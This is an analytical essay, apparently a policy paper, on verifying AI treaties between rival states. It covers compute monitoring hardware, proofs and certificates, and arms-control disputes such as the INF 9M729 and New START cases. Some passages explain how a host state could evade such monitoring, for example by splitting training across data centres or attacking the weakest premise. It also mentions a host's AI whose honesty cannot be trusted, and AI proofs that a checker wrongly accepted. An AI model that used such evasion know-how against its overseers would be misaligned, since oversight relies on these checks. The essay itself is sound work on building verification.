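Network taps don't require trust in the AI chips they monitor, but the chips could also provide evidence about themselves. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved programs and signs the results with a built-in key. This signed evidence, called an attestation, could identify which model produced an answer. Enclaves are fast and already on sale, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

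But the two states would have to trust the whole chip, including its designer and manufacturer. Nvidia is American and Huawei is Chinese, so at least one state would depend on a chip designed in the other. Baker and colleagues report that researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security features of this kind in 2024, and manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after a chip is made. The host also keeps the chips in its own building, and physical access makes enclaves easier to attack.

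A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts security in a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip. This processor monitors the chip's inputs and outputs and can block forbidden work, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which two rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor, and the device locks if the processors' outputs differ. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure, though they could each build one and put one inside the other. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie put the security measures at 5 per cent of the chip's cost, or 10 per cent with duplicate parts.

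Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If 1,000 devices had been sabotaged, taking apart one in every 1,000 finished devices would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in under two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a longer estimate for security mechanisms built into chips, which would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use.

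*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system designed to stop researchers from misreporting their experiments by recording how a model was trained. Training adjusts a model's numbers, called parameters, in many small steps. At each step, the system records a hash of the training data and fingerprints of the parameters before and after, and links each record to the previous one. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that they followed the declared method. The fingerprint combines many parameters in such a way that anyone who tampers with them must alter a large number to keep the fingerprint unchanged, and repeating the step is likely to expose this.

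In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, witnesses added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to the memory needed. The practical version relies on a program that runs on the trainer's own computer, with its code scrambled so that the trainer can't forge its signatures. This may deter a dishonest researcher, but a state could assign hundreds of experts and AI agents to unscramble the code. The monitor must also know the model's exact starting state, and a valid witness for one model doesn't show that the host trained no others.

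Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust in hardware. The host could keep a declared model secret and still prove that the model produced a given answer. The monitor could check the proof at home in seconds, but producing it takes much longer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that it takes nearly 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed a text of 2,048 tokens. Proving one step of fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model, takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving is getting faster, though. Xia and colleagues list a newer system from the company Attestable that proves 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. That is about 20 times faster per token, although the two systems ran on different chips and aren't directly comparable.

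Random sampling makes even the slower method useful. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips out of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the monitor could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 chips for the same result. The proofs could replace the secure room, but the monitor would still need the taps to check that the proofs were about the real traffic.

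| Source of evidence | What needs mutual trust | Cost | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps and a secure room | Splitters, one-way links and physical security | About €22.5 million to store a year of output from 100,000 chips, plus equipment and guards | Pilots under way, full design not built |
| Secure enclaves | The whole chip and its maker | Low, since the feature is built in | On sale, but doubtful against a hostile state |
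| FlexHEG | The tamper-proof enclosure, if each side supplies a processor | Perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost | Needs years of development |
| Training witnesses | The scrambled program and the recorded starting state | Up to 19 per cent more time and 11 per cent more memory | Tested up to 2 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptography and the link to real traffic | About 1,000 times the original work for fine-tuning | Practical for samples from medium-sized models |

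### What counts as a training run?

All these systems would need a specification, and its most important terms are still vague. The EU's limit is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of an AI chip. Ansari points out that the EU can't measure these independently and relies on the figures that companies report. Even with an accurate meter, the specification would still have to define which operations to count.

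Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10²⁵ operations. A host uses 8 × 10²⁴ to train a model on text, another 3 × 10²⁴ for an older model to write practice problems, and 4 × 10²⁴ to train the new model on those problems. If a run means only the initial training, the host is within the limit. If it includes the later training, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, and if it also includes writing the problems, the total is 1.5 × 10²⁵. The treaty would also have to specify whether "compute used" covers failed attempts and small experiments, and whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

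Training and inference are also hard to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. A host could generate the answers in one data centre and update the model in another. Amodo gives "This compute is only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim to verify. The host could truthfully certify this claim for the first data centre, even if most of the computation for training happened there.

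Other terms raise similar questions. If a host slightly adjusts an approved model, the states may disagree about whether the result is a new model that needs approval. The treaty must also specify whether several small sites that train one model together count as one data centre. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips for several months, which is precise enough for a research paper but not for a checker to apply. "AI chip" needs a definition as well. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, and Aarne and Petrie think a treaty could probably exempt them, but a host might then try to buy the exempt chips in large numbers.

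Any fixed limit will also become outdated. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, after three years a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would be as capable as one that had needed 8 × 10²⁵ when the states signed. Aarne and Petrie therefore recommend reviewing and renegotiating such limits. Without a review, a host could keep producing valid certificates while building the kind of model the limit was supposed to prevent.

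## Does the set of things to be trusted get smaller?

A trusted base can be small in three senses. It can have few components, its components can be easy to inspect, or few of them can need mutual trust, meaning both sides have to rely on them. A change that makes the base smaller in one sense can make it larger in another.

### Fewer parts, simpler parts or fewer shared parts

Simmons's chained signatures add a second signing module that can break, but neither state has to trust the module its rival supplied. A second checker and the optical splitters in a data centre also add parts that can fail, but they remove the need to trust a particular component. Someone who only counted components would reject all of these designs.

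If the host in the plant treaty hands over a zero-knowledge proof instead of its thirty signed readings, the host has to rely on the proof system to keep the readings secret, and the monitor has to rely on it to rule out false claims. This makes the trusted base larger in all three senses. In return, the host can keep its readings secret without a shared machine that reads the data and reports only a verdict. Such a machine would require even more mutual trust.

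Hiding the data also makes it harder to recover from a mistake. Zcash is a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep payments private. According to the crypto news site Bankless, its developers fixed a flaw that could have let someone create counterfeit coins, but they can't yet prove that nobody did. Each proof showed only that a transaction followed the programmed rules, not that the rules were right. If the plant treaty's specification had a gap, a monitor with the thirty readings could add them up again under a corrected rule, but one with only hashes and a proof would have to ask the host for a new proof.

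Between rival states, the number of components that both must trust matters most, since neither can repair or replace a shared component without the other's consent. Ease of inspection comes next, because it determines how much trouble each shared component will cause. For example, ten fused-glass splitters are a smaller problem than one shared chip. The total number of components matters least, although every extra part can still break and start a dispute.

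### A car that has to prove the road is clear

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) tried to shrink the trusted base of a self-driving car. The software that interprets a car's sensors is usually too complicated to verify, so they had it submit a certificate for each action it proposed, such as driving on. They then wrote a small monitor that blocks any action without a valid certificate.

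Their main example uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with reflected laser light. In falling snow, some of the light bounces off snowflakes close to the car. The main software works out which readings came from snow, leaves them out, and puts the rest in the certificate. The sensor has signed every reading, so the main software can omit readings but can't invent them. The monitoring program then checks three things:

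- Every point in the certificate is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- The points reach all the edges of the lane ahead.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than an agreed limit.

If the certificate passes, nothing taller and wider than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. The program doesn't have to recognise snow. It also doesn't rely on the main software to report every obstacle, because omitting a large obstacle's readings would create a gap.

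Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. When they altered the main software so that it wrongly filtered out the cables, the monitoring program detected the gap and rejected the certificate. The monitoring program had 32 lines of code, while the software that produced the certificate had 2,162. All but 98 of those 2,162 lines were in two general-purpose libraries, so the comparison depends on counting them, which is reasonable because a bug in a library could also cause a crash. The difference would probably be much greater in a real car, because the test software used no machine learning.

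This is a large improvement in the first two senses. But Jackson and colleagues state that the sensors and the devices that steer and brake the car stay in the trusted base. They also acknowledge that a paper bag can produce the same gap as a falling rock, and that a tall, very thin object could go unnoticed. The certificate still proves what it is supposed to prove in these cases, but that doesn't guarantee the road is safe.

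The design would be less useful for a treaty, because a host might have good reason to tamper with a sensor in its plant, while a car's owner has no reason to tamper with the car's lidar. The monitor would no longer need to trust the host's analysis software, but both states would still have to rely on the sensor.

Jackson and colleagues add that a designer has to justify the claim that a component lies outside the trusted base. Even specialists can disagree about where the boundary is. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, a company that formally verifies its code. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both could be right if Symbolic Software means the libraries that customers install and CE Labs means only the parts that come with a proof. Symbolic Software's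 account is not neutral, since it is a party to the dispute. Two states could easily have the same argument about a treaty's "verified" monitoring system.

### A ceiling on what a certificate can add

A hypothetical calculation shows how much a certificate can help. Suppose the host works out the plant's output from thousands of measurements, using a large program that the monitor can't inspect. The monitor assigns a probability of 0.80 that this analysis is right, 0.98 that the data are authentic, 0.95 that the sensors are accurate, 0.95 that the provenance is right, and 0.90 that the specification matches the treaty. The calculation omits completeness because a figure for what the host may have hidden would be little more than a guess.

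If these premises are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.80 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.64.

A certificate with a good checker might raise the reliability of the analysis to 0.999. The product then rises to about 0.80, which cuts the chance of a wrong conclusion from 36 to 20 per cent. A perfect analysis would add almost nothing more, because the reliabilities of the other four premises multiply to 0.796. The table compares this with other improvements.

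| Situation | Chance that all premises hold | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 0.637 | Analysis, 0.80 |
| Certificate, analysis at 0.999 | 0.795 | Specification, 0.90 |
| Perfect analysis | 0.796 | Specification, 0.90 |
| Certificate, and authenticity raised to 0.999 | 0.811 | Specification, 0.90 |
| Certificate, and specification raised to 0.99 | 0.875 | Accuracy and provenance, 0.95 |

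Once the states have a certificate, making the checker even more reliable is therefore a waste of effort. They would gain far more from a better specification.

The premises are unlikely to be independent, however. A corrupt guard who lets someone replace a sensor could also let someone break a seal. The five figures therefore give only a range for the chance that every premise holds. If the failures overlap as much as possible, that chance equals the chance that the weakest premise holds, which is 0.90 with the certificate. If the failures never overlap, their probabilities add up to 0.221, and the chance that every premise holds falls to about 0.78.

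### The host picks the weakest premise

These limits still treat each figure as fixed, as if the host could fail only by chance. In the discussion that follows *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro distinguishes uncertainties that an adversary can't affect from those it can. Ordinary probability is enough for the first kind. But an engineer who calculates a bridge's strength from the known properties of steel can be badly wrong if someone has interfered with how the beams were made.

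Suppose, then, that the figures are the chances that each premise would survive a deliberate attack, and that the host expects only one attempt before the monitor becomes suspicious. Without a certificate, the host would attack the analysis and succeed 20 per cent of the time. With one, it would attack the specification and succeed 10 per cent of the time. Raising authenticity from 0.98 to 0.999 would improve the product but wouldn't reduce the host's best chance, because the host wouldn't attack the signatures anyway. Raising the specification to 0.99 would halve that chance to 5 per cent, and the host would attack the sensors or the seals instead.

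For a monitor that fears deliberate cheating, the weakest premise is therefore a better guide than the product. The host will also consider the consequences of a failed attempt. Breaking a seal leaves evidence, but the host's experts can search a specification for gaps in private for as long as they like. If they find one, the monitor's estimate of 0.90 no longer means much, because the host knows that the specification is wrong. The host might therefore attack the specification first, even if a seal were slightly easier to defeat.

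### Can anyone prove things about the physical world?

Some researchers think that better models and proofs could raise the ceiling much higher. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that the behaviour of physical, digital and even social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". An untrusted AI could then design a machine and prove that it is safe, and people could check the proof with little effort. They imagine chips that run only programs that come with such a proof, and DNA synthesis machines that won't operate without one. They also point out that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. That is true of logic, but a checker can still accept a false proof, as Lean's kernel did in 2026 with proofs from AI systems.

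Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, gives the best-known reply in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one method among several, but he says that when a proof depends on a model of the world, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather that time went to studying the threats directly. He thinks proving a DNA sequence harmless to humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

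Andrew Dickson, another critic, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that software bugs would not make the landing fail, but the proof did not cover the rest of the spacecraft or even rule out a faulty transistor in its computer. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would raise the success rate only from 50 to 60 per cent. Dickson also asks how the owner of a DNA machine could know that the proof describes that particular machine, which is again a question about the provenance premise.

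Defenders have several replies. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers have made great progress by modelling the physical world. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence that imperfect models can be very useful, but weaker evidence about their use between rivals, because people who build bridges almost always want them to stand.

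A model also doesn't need to predict everything. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that where human behaviour is too complicated to predict, the model could list a wide range of things people might do, and the proof could cover all of them. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models of the world are possible. This last argument is insufficient because a proof of safety has to rule out every plan that might work, while an attacker needs to understand only one that does.

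Omohundro has answered the objection about DNA by proposing a simpler rule, under which the machine would make only sequences that a public authority had approved and signed. The proof would then not need to cover effects on the human body. This is a much more realistic goal, and secure hardware could enforce most of this rule. But the authority would have to judge whether each sequence is harmless, so the critics are right that the hard scientific question remains.

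Hatfield-Dodds and Ben Goldhaber bet on a small practical test, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has produced a verified design and made at least three such locks by the end of 2026. If the locks exist, experts get until the end of 2027 to try to pick one. Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10 per cent, because no relevant project had started in the first six months. His low estimate reflects the lack of effort more than the feasibility of such a lock. One participant in the discussion asked whether an electronic key with adjustable teeth would count as a pick, so even a lock needs a careful specification.

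Some of the defenders have since concentrated on software. In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI could write code and prove it correct in 82 per cent of attempts in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27 per cent in Lean. His team is using the method to build a verified version of the messaging app Signal, with a checker of about 300 lines.

The British programme that Ammann directs has made a similar change. It cancelled a planned second round of projects that would have given quantitative guarantees for AI in physical systems, and turned mainly to cybersecurity. The official reason is that AI advanced faster than expected, not that the method failed. The projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI, but companies had already made it openly available. The programme also cancelled an earlier competition to train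 specialised AI. David Dalrymple, who led the programme at the time, told its funding agency, ARIA (2025), that he expected ordinary AI models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme still hopes to verify systems such as electricity grids, but software is easier to verify because the proof mostly has to describe other code.

Treaty certificates have to prove much less than the certificates Tegmark and Omohundro hoped for. A certificate for June's output describes readings that already exist, so it doesn't have to predict how a virus or a crowd will behave. The critics' arguments about the difficulty of simulating the world therefore matter little here, but their arguments about identifying the right machine and writing the right specification still apply fully. A hostile host makes both of those problems worse.

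### When trust only moves

A monitor that accepts the host's own analysis must also trust the sensors, the seals and the wording of the treaty. A certificate removes the analysis from that list and leaves most of the other items unchanged. Those items only look more important because the largest uncertainty is gone. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint, applied to treaties, would be that certificates merely relocate trust, but taken literally, this is mostly wrong.

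Unlike the other premises, the formal specification may be something the certificate adds. Human inspectors can apply a treaty's ordinary wording and notice when a result is absurd, while a checker applies the formal version literally. Suppose inspectors would apply the treaty correctly with probability 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the specification. The other premises are the same either way, so they cancel out. With an analysis that is 80 per cent reliable, the old method scores 0.80 × 0.97, or about 0.78, and the certificate scores 0.999 × 0.90, or about 0.90. But if the old analysis was more than about 93 per cent reliable, switching to the certificate would make the monitor's conclusion less reliable. The states could avoid this by keeping the inspectors and treating the certificate as extra evidence.

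The relocation thesis fails most clearly when a certificate replaces trust in a large, opaque system that only one side could inspect. Suppose a host used its own AI to search a year of data-centre traffic and report that every workload was allowed. The monitor would have to trust a system that the host, its rival, had trained and might not fully understand. If the AI had to support each claim with evidence that the monitor's own computers could check, the monitor would no longer have to rely on the AI's honesty or competence. It would still have to trust the network taps and the definition of an allowed workload, but it had to trust those before.

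The thesis holds when nobody doubted the analysis. The dispute over Soviet test yields was about the rock under Semipalatinsk, not the arithmetic, and Iran and the IAEA do not dispute how to add up quantities of uranium. In such cases the reliability of the analysis was already close to 1, so a certificate could barely improve overall reliability.

Warhead inspections fall somewhere in between. Bubble detectors remove the electronic information barrier, so both states have less to trust. But the states still have to agree that the reference warhead is genuine.

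## Are the remaining disputes easier to settle?

When a certificate settles a dispute about the host's calculations, the two states may then argue about a sensor, an object or the meaning of a word. That could still be an improvement if the new dispute were easier to settle than the old one.

### Reasons to welcome the new argument

When a monitor distrusts a huge secret analysis, it can only say so, and the host will insist that the analysis is right. A certificate lists its inputs and specification, so the monitor has to name the premise it doubts. In the dispute over Soviet test yields, for example, two analysts could have narrowed their disagreement to whether one constant was above or below 4.37.

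Two states can test such a narrow question together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Joint Verification Experiment. They can also ask outsiders to run their own checkers on the same signed data. And they can raise the question while still drafting the specification, before either has accused the other of cheating. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. It recommends similar joint tests for AI agreements, in much shorter cycles, so that governments learn what the equipment can detect and what information it leaks before they commit to a position.

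### Reasons for doubt

With a precise rule, a state also knows exactly how to stay outside it. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in tests (Reagan Library, 1987). The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that Russia's RS-26 missile flew about 5,800 kilometres in May 2012, which put it outside the ban even though it flew only 2,050 kilometres in its next two tests.

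The short flights may have had an innocent purpose, since they ended at the site where Russia tests its missile-defence radars. But a certificate that the RS-26 had once flown more than 5,500 kilometres would have been true and easy to check even if Russia meant to aim the missile at much closer targets. The INF Treaty's chief American negotiator had told the Senate in 1988 that the rule allowed this. The State Department later added that a missile might still fall under the treaty if its long flight had used a different configuration, but it didn't say whether the Soviet Union agreed. A missile that escaped the treaty this way did, however, count towards the limits on intercontinental missiles.

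Definitions can also affect a state's interests far more than calculations do. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from seismology. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

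Daley adds that opponents of an agreement can exploit a technical finding. Opponents of a test ban, for example, chose the assumptions that made decoupling look easiest and argued that any remaining risk was too much. If a certificate listed every premise, such opponents could easily find some to call unproven.

### What the record looks like

The International Group on Global Security's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007) offers a way to test these arguments. It notes that suspicions can arise without deliberate cheating, and distinguishes between differing interpretations of obligations, differing assessments of evidence, and unforeseen circumstances. The table shows how some of its cases ended.

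| Dispute | Source of the dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe covered naval infantry | Interpretation | The Soviet Union soon accepted the Western reading |
| A new, broader American reading of the 1972 treaty on missile defence | Interpretation | The United States returned to the old reading, then left the treaty in 2002 |
| Purpose of a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | Evidence | The Soviet Union admitted a breach and dismantled the radar |
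| Anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Evidence | Russia's president admitted in 1992 that a weapons plant had leaked |
| A flash over the ocean south of Africa, 1979 | Evidence | Unresolved |
| Alleged toxin attacks in Laos and Cambodia | Evidence | Unresolved; a UN team could not enter the area |
| A tremor beneath the Kara Sea, 1997 | Evidence | Consultations and more data pointed to an earthquake |
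| The end of the Warsaw Pact, around which the 1990 treaty was built | Unforeseen circumstances | The parties adapted the treaty |

The group chose these cases as illustrations, so the proportions mean little. Still, disputes over wording and evidence were not reliably easy to settle. The arguments about evidence ended when somebody obtained new data or when a government confessed, which took 13 years for Sverdlovsk. The 1979 flash remains unexplained partly because only one satellite detected it and nobody reported seismic or radioactive traces. A certificate couldn't have supplied the missing sensor, the access to Laos or the confession.

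### How far could the 9M729 fly?

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty was mainly about evidence. Both governments accepted the 500-kilometre limit, but they disagreed about whether the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile, could fly farther. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", so a state couldn't make a long-range cruise missile legal by testing it only over short distances. But this rule was harder to check than the one for ballistic missiles. A cruise missile can change direction or stop with fuel left, so the Congressional Research Service thinks one observed flight would rarely be enough to estimate its range. Analysts would also want to know the missile's weight and fuel capacity.

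The treaty allowed cruise missiles of any range on ships and aircraft, and a state could test these missiles on land from a fixed launcher used only for tests. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a press statement from November 2018, explains how Russia allegedly abused this exception. Russia first flew the 9M729 "well over 500 kilometers" from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight looked legal on its own. The violation emerged only when American analysts concluded that the same type of missile had made both kinds of flight.

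A specification that judged one test at a time would therefore have passed every flight in the American account. It would instead have had to ban every missile of any type that had flown from a mobile launcher and had flown 500 kilometres or more in any test. A checker could apply this rule instantly, but it would need a record of which missile made each flight, and Russia would have supplied that record.

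The United States knew about the tests in 2008 but at first thought the missile might be a legal one for ships or aircraft. It raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and made the accusation public in July 2014. It gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of companies that built the missile, but didn't publish its flight data. According to Coats, Russia acknowledged the missile only after the United States published its Russian name, and then said its range was legal.

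On 23 January 2019, Russia showed foreign military attachés and journalists the 9M729's container and a four-missile launcher (TASS, *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*). Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres, 10 less than the older 9M728's. Podvig (2019), in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, notes that a diagram at the briefing showed the two missiles with virtually the same engine and fuel tank. Russia said the new missile was 53 centimetres longer because it had a larger warhead and a different guidance system. Matveyevsky also said that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site from 2008 to 2014, except intercontinental ones, had stayed below the treaty's limit.

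No American or NATO officials attended. The US government regarded the display as a publicity exercise and had good reasons to doubt its value as evidence. A missile's container does not reveal its range. The comparison with the 9M728 proved little, because some analysts suspected that the older missile could fly several times further than the 360 kilometres it had flown in tests. Even a thorough examination would have covered only the missile Russia chose to exhibit. Podvig adds that the table of tests at the briefing left out naval missiles, so it was unclear whether Matveyevsky's statement covered them.

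Podvig nevertheless thought that Russia had provided new information and that the United States should now say which Russian statement was false. This was a fair request because Coats had contradicted Russia only in general terms. A date and a distance for one long flight would have given other governments something definite to ask Moscow about.

The disputed premises were about provenance (which missile had made the long flights) and completeness (whether Russia's list included all of them). A certificate based on Russia's own list would not have settled either question. Signed readings from every launch at the site might have helped if the two states had started collecting them before 2008, but inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001.

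A joint measurement would have been more useful. Inspectors could have picked a missile at random from a Russian unit, measured its tank and run its engine to see how fast it burned fuel. They wouldn't have needed great precision, because the United States claimed the range was far above the limit. Even then, the two sides might have disagreed about the definition. Matveyevsky said the range depended on how much fuel the factory put in, and the treaty didn't say whether a partly filled tank could be part of a missile's "standard design".

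Eight days before the display, Russian diplomats had offered to demonstrate that the missile couldn't fly further than the treaty allowed. In return, they wanted the United States to show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania couldn't fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the 9M729. President Trump had already announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, citing both Russia's violation and China's absence from it. The Moscow Times' *Russia, in Effort to Defuse U.S. Nuclear Dispute, Displays New Missile* reports that Russia called the accusation a pretext and said Washington had described its decision as final. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

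The American accusation is credible because two very different administrations made it and Russia refused for years to acknowledge that the missile existed. But anyone outside the two governments has to take the flight data on trust.

### When is a launch tube no longer a launch tube?

Russia's complaint about New START was a dispute over the treaty's wording, and the facts were mostly clear. The treaty allowed each side a combined total of 800 launchers and heavy bombers. A side could remove one from the count by making it "incapable" of using nuclear weapons, in a way the other side could confirm. The Arms Control Association reported that in February 2018 the United States declared a total of exactly 800. Russia objected that this left out 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers whose conversion it couldn't confirm. Including all 97 would have raised the American total to 897.

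Podvig (2018), in *New START controversies*, explains that the Americans removed the gas generators, which push a missile out of its tube, from four tubes on each of 14 submarines and bolted the covers shut. They apparently didn't deny that this was reversible. They argued that the treaty didn't require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes for as long as the treaty was in force. Russia thought a tube the Americans could restore was still a launcher.

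If a conversion was ambiguous, the treaty required a demonstration, but it didn't say that the demonstration had to convince anyone. Podvig at first thought that Russia was probably right and that the Americans should pour concrete into the tubes or do something similar. He then found that the treaty's protocol listed removing a gas generator among the permitted methods, and concluded that Russia's case was weaker than he had thought, though it still had some merit. Bombers are even harder to judge, because no bomber conversion is truly irreversible. The only difference between a nuclear bomber and a converted one may be a socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to the aircraft.

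The disputed premise was therefore that the specification matched the obligation. Sensors and seals could have supported a daily certificate that all 56 covers were still shut, which would have satisfied the American reading but been irrelevant under the Russian one. The two sides might have done better to agree on a number, such as a minimum of six months' shipyard work to restore a tube. They could then have tested it by timing engineers as they restored one.

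A smaller Russian complaint concerned four silos that the United States used for training. The treaty counted any "full-scale" silo launcher used for training, but the Americans said these silos were replicas that could never launch a missile. Podvig largely agreed, and pointed out that one of the air bases had once offered the public a tour of its training silo, so a short visit might have settled the dispute.

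New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission for such problems, which met 19 times before February 2023. The United States also held exhibitions of the converted tubes and bombers. In 2017, the two governments considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement but never issued one. In 2018, a Russian official said that Moscow would discuss extending the treaty only when the United States fully complied. Yet the two states extended it for five years in February 2021 without resolving the complaint.

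Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Bugos (2023), in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, writes that Russia called off a commission session planned for November 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty and accused the United States of a "material breach". It repeated its complaint about the conversions, but President Putin's main grievance was Western policy in the war in Ukraine. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) adds that Russia rejected an emergency commission session in March 2023 and was still refusing to meet in 2024.

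The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an agreed meaning of "incapable". In its statement that day, the Russian Foreign Ministry still gave the unsatisfactory implementation of "certain aspects" of the treaty as one reason Russia had suspended it. The difference between the two readings matters more now because the treaty no longer prevents the United States from reopening the bolted tubes or gives Russia any right to inspect them. A tube filled with concrete would have stayed unusable. According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), there were no active negotiations on new limits that month.

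This dispute lasted at least eight years, although it should have been easy to settle because it was specific, concerned a known number of objects and did not require either side to reveal how its spies worked. But it did less damage than the argument about the 9M729, since inspections continued until the pandemic and both governments chose to extend the treaty. A dispute over wording may therefore be easier to live with than a dispute over hidden facts, even if it is no easier to settle. Two cases are weak evidence for this, because politics could also explain the difference. In 2021 both governments still wanted New START, whereas by late 2018 neither seemed very attached to the INF Treaty.

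### Experiments, commissions and agreed steps

Joint experiments are best at settling disputes about physical quantities. They require access, which is why China's refusal to allow seismic stations near Lop Nor matters so much. They also require two governments that want to know the answer. They can't settle a dispute about what a word means, although timing the restoration of a launch tube could show how much such a dispute matters.

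Standing commissions have a better record than the New START case suggests. The International Group on Global Security found that American and Soviet commissions, which met regularly and in private, handled many problems reasonably efficiently. The commission for START, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START, issued more than 100 agreements and joint statements.

A commission would be especially useful for certificates because it could correct the specification. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone who interprets a treaty must take into account what its parties later agree it means, and such an agreement can in effect amend it. The parties to the 1990 treaty on conventional forces used this method in 1993. Two states that discovered a gap in a formal specification could repair it the same way, without a new treaty. But commissions generally work by consensus. The INF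 Treaty's Special Verification Commission discussed the 9M729 in November 2016 and December 2017 and made no progress. The dispute over zero-yield testing has no working commission.

Agreed steps for handling anomalies can keep small problems from growing. The International Group recommends that inspectors and their escorts first try to resolve a problem on the spot. If they fail, the problem goes to private consultations, then to a commission or technical secretariat, then to an executive council, and only in exceptional cases to the UN Security Council. It is best to resolve problems early because decisions become more political at each step.

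The group also recommends different remedies for different causes. If the obligation is ambiguous, the states should clarify it or stop trying to verify it. If the measurement is uncertain, they need better instruments. If inspectors can't see enough, a challenge inspection may help. Only an actual breach calls for enforcement. Sorting disputes by cause would help with the attribution problem in AI agreements, where a failed check may mean either cheating or a faulty disk. Reporting trouble early also helps. Some states that were going to miss their deadlines for destroying chemical weapons explained the delay in advance and asked for extensions, which increased trust in them.

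There is much less support for the hope that rivals could argue their case before third parties. In 2007, the International Group knew of no arms control treaty that let a party take a dispute to a court whose judgement the other had to accept. The Security Council can act, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto its decisions. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, has dispute panels, and about two-thirds of the cases that reach it end in consultations. It works well because its members want trade disputes settled. Arms control disputes usually have no judge, but signed data and a valid certificate could help a state persuade its allies and the public.

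### When one side prefers no answer

All these methods depend on both states wanting an answer. Coats believed that Russia was building illegal missiles and wanted to keep the United States bound by the INF Treaty in the meantime. If so, every year of inconclusive talks helped Moscow. By January 2019, the United States had little to gain from an answer either, because a convincing Russian demonstration would have weakened the American case for leaving the treaty. As long as the New START dispute continued, the United States could keep its reversible conversions and Russia had a complaint to use in later negotiations.

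Retaliation is one way to penalize delay. After Russia stopped sending data in 2023, the United States withheld its own data and later its notifications about missiles and launchers. Russia didn't resume sending data, and the Americans lost track of details. The State Department was highly confident that Russia hadn't gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024, but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads at times.

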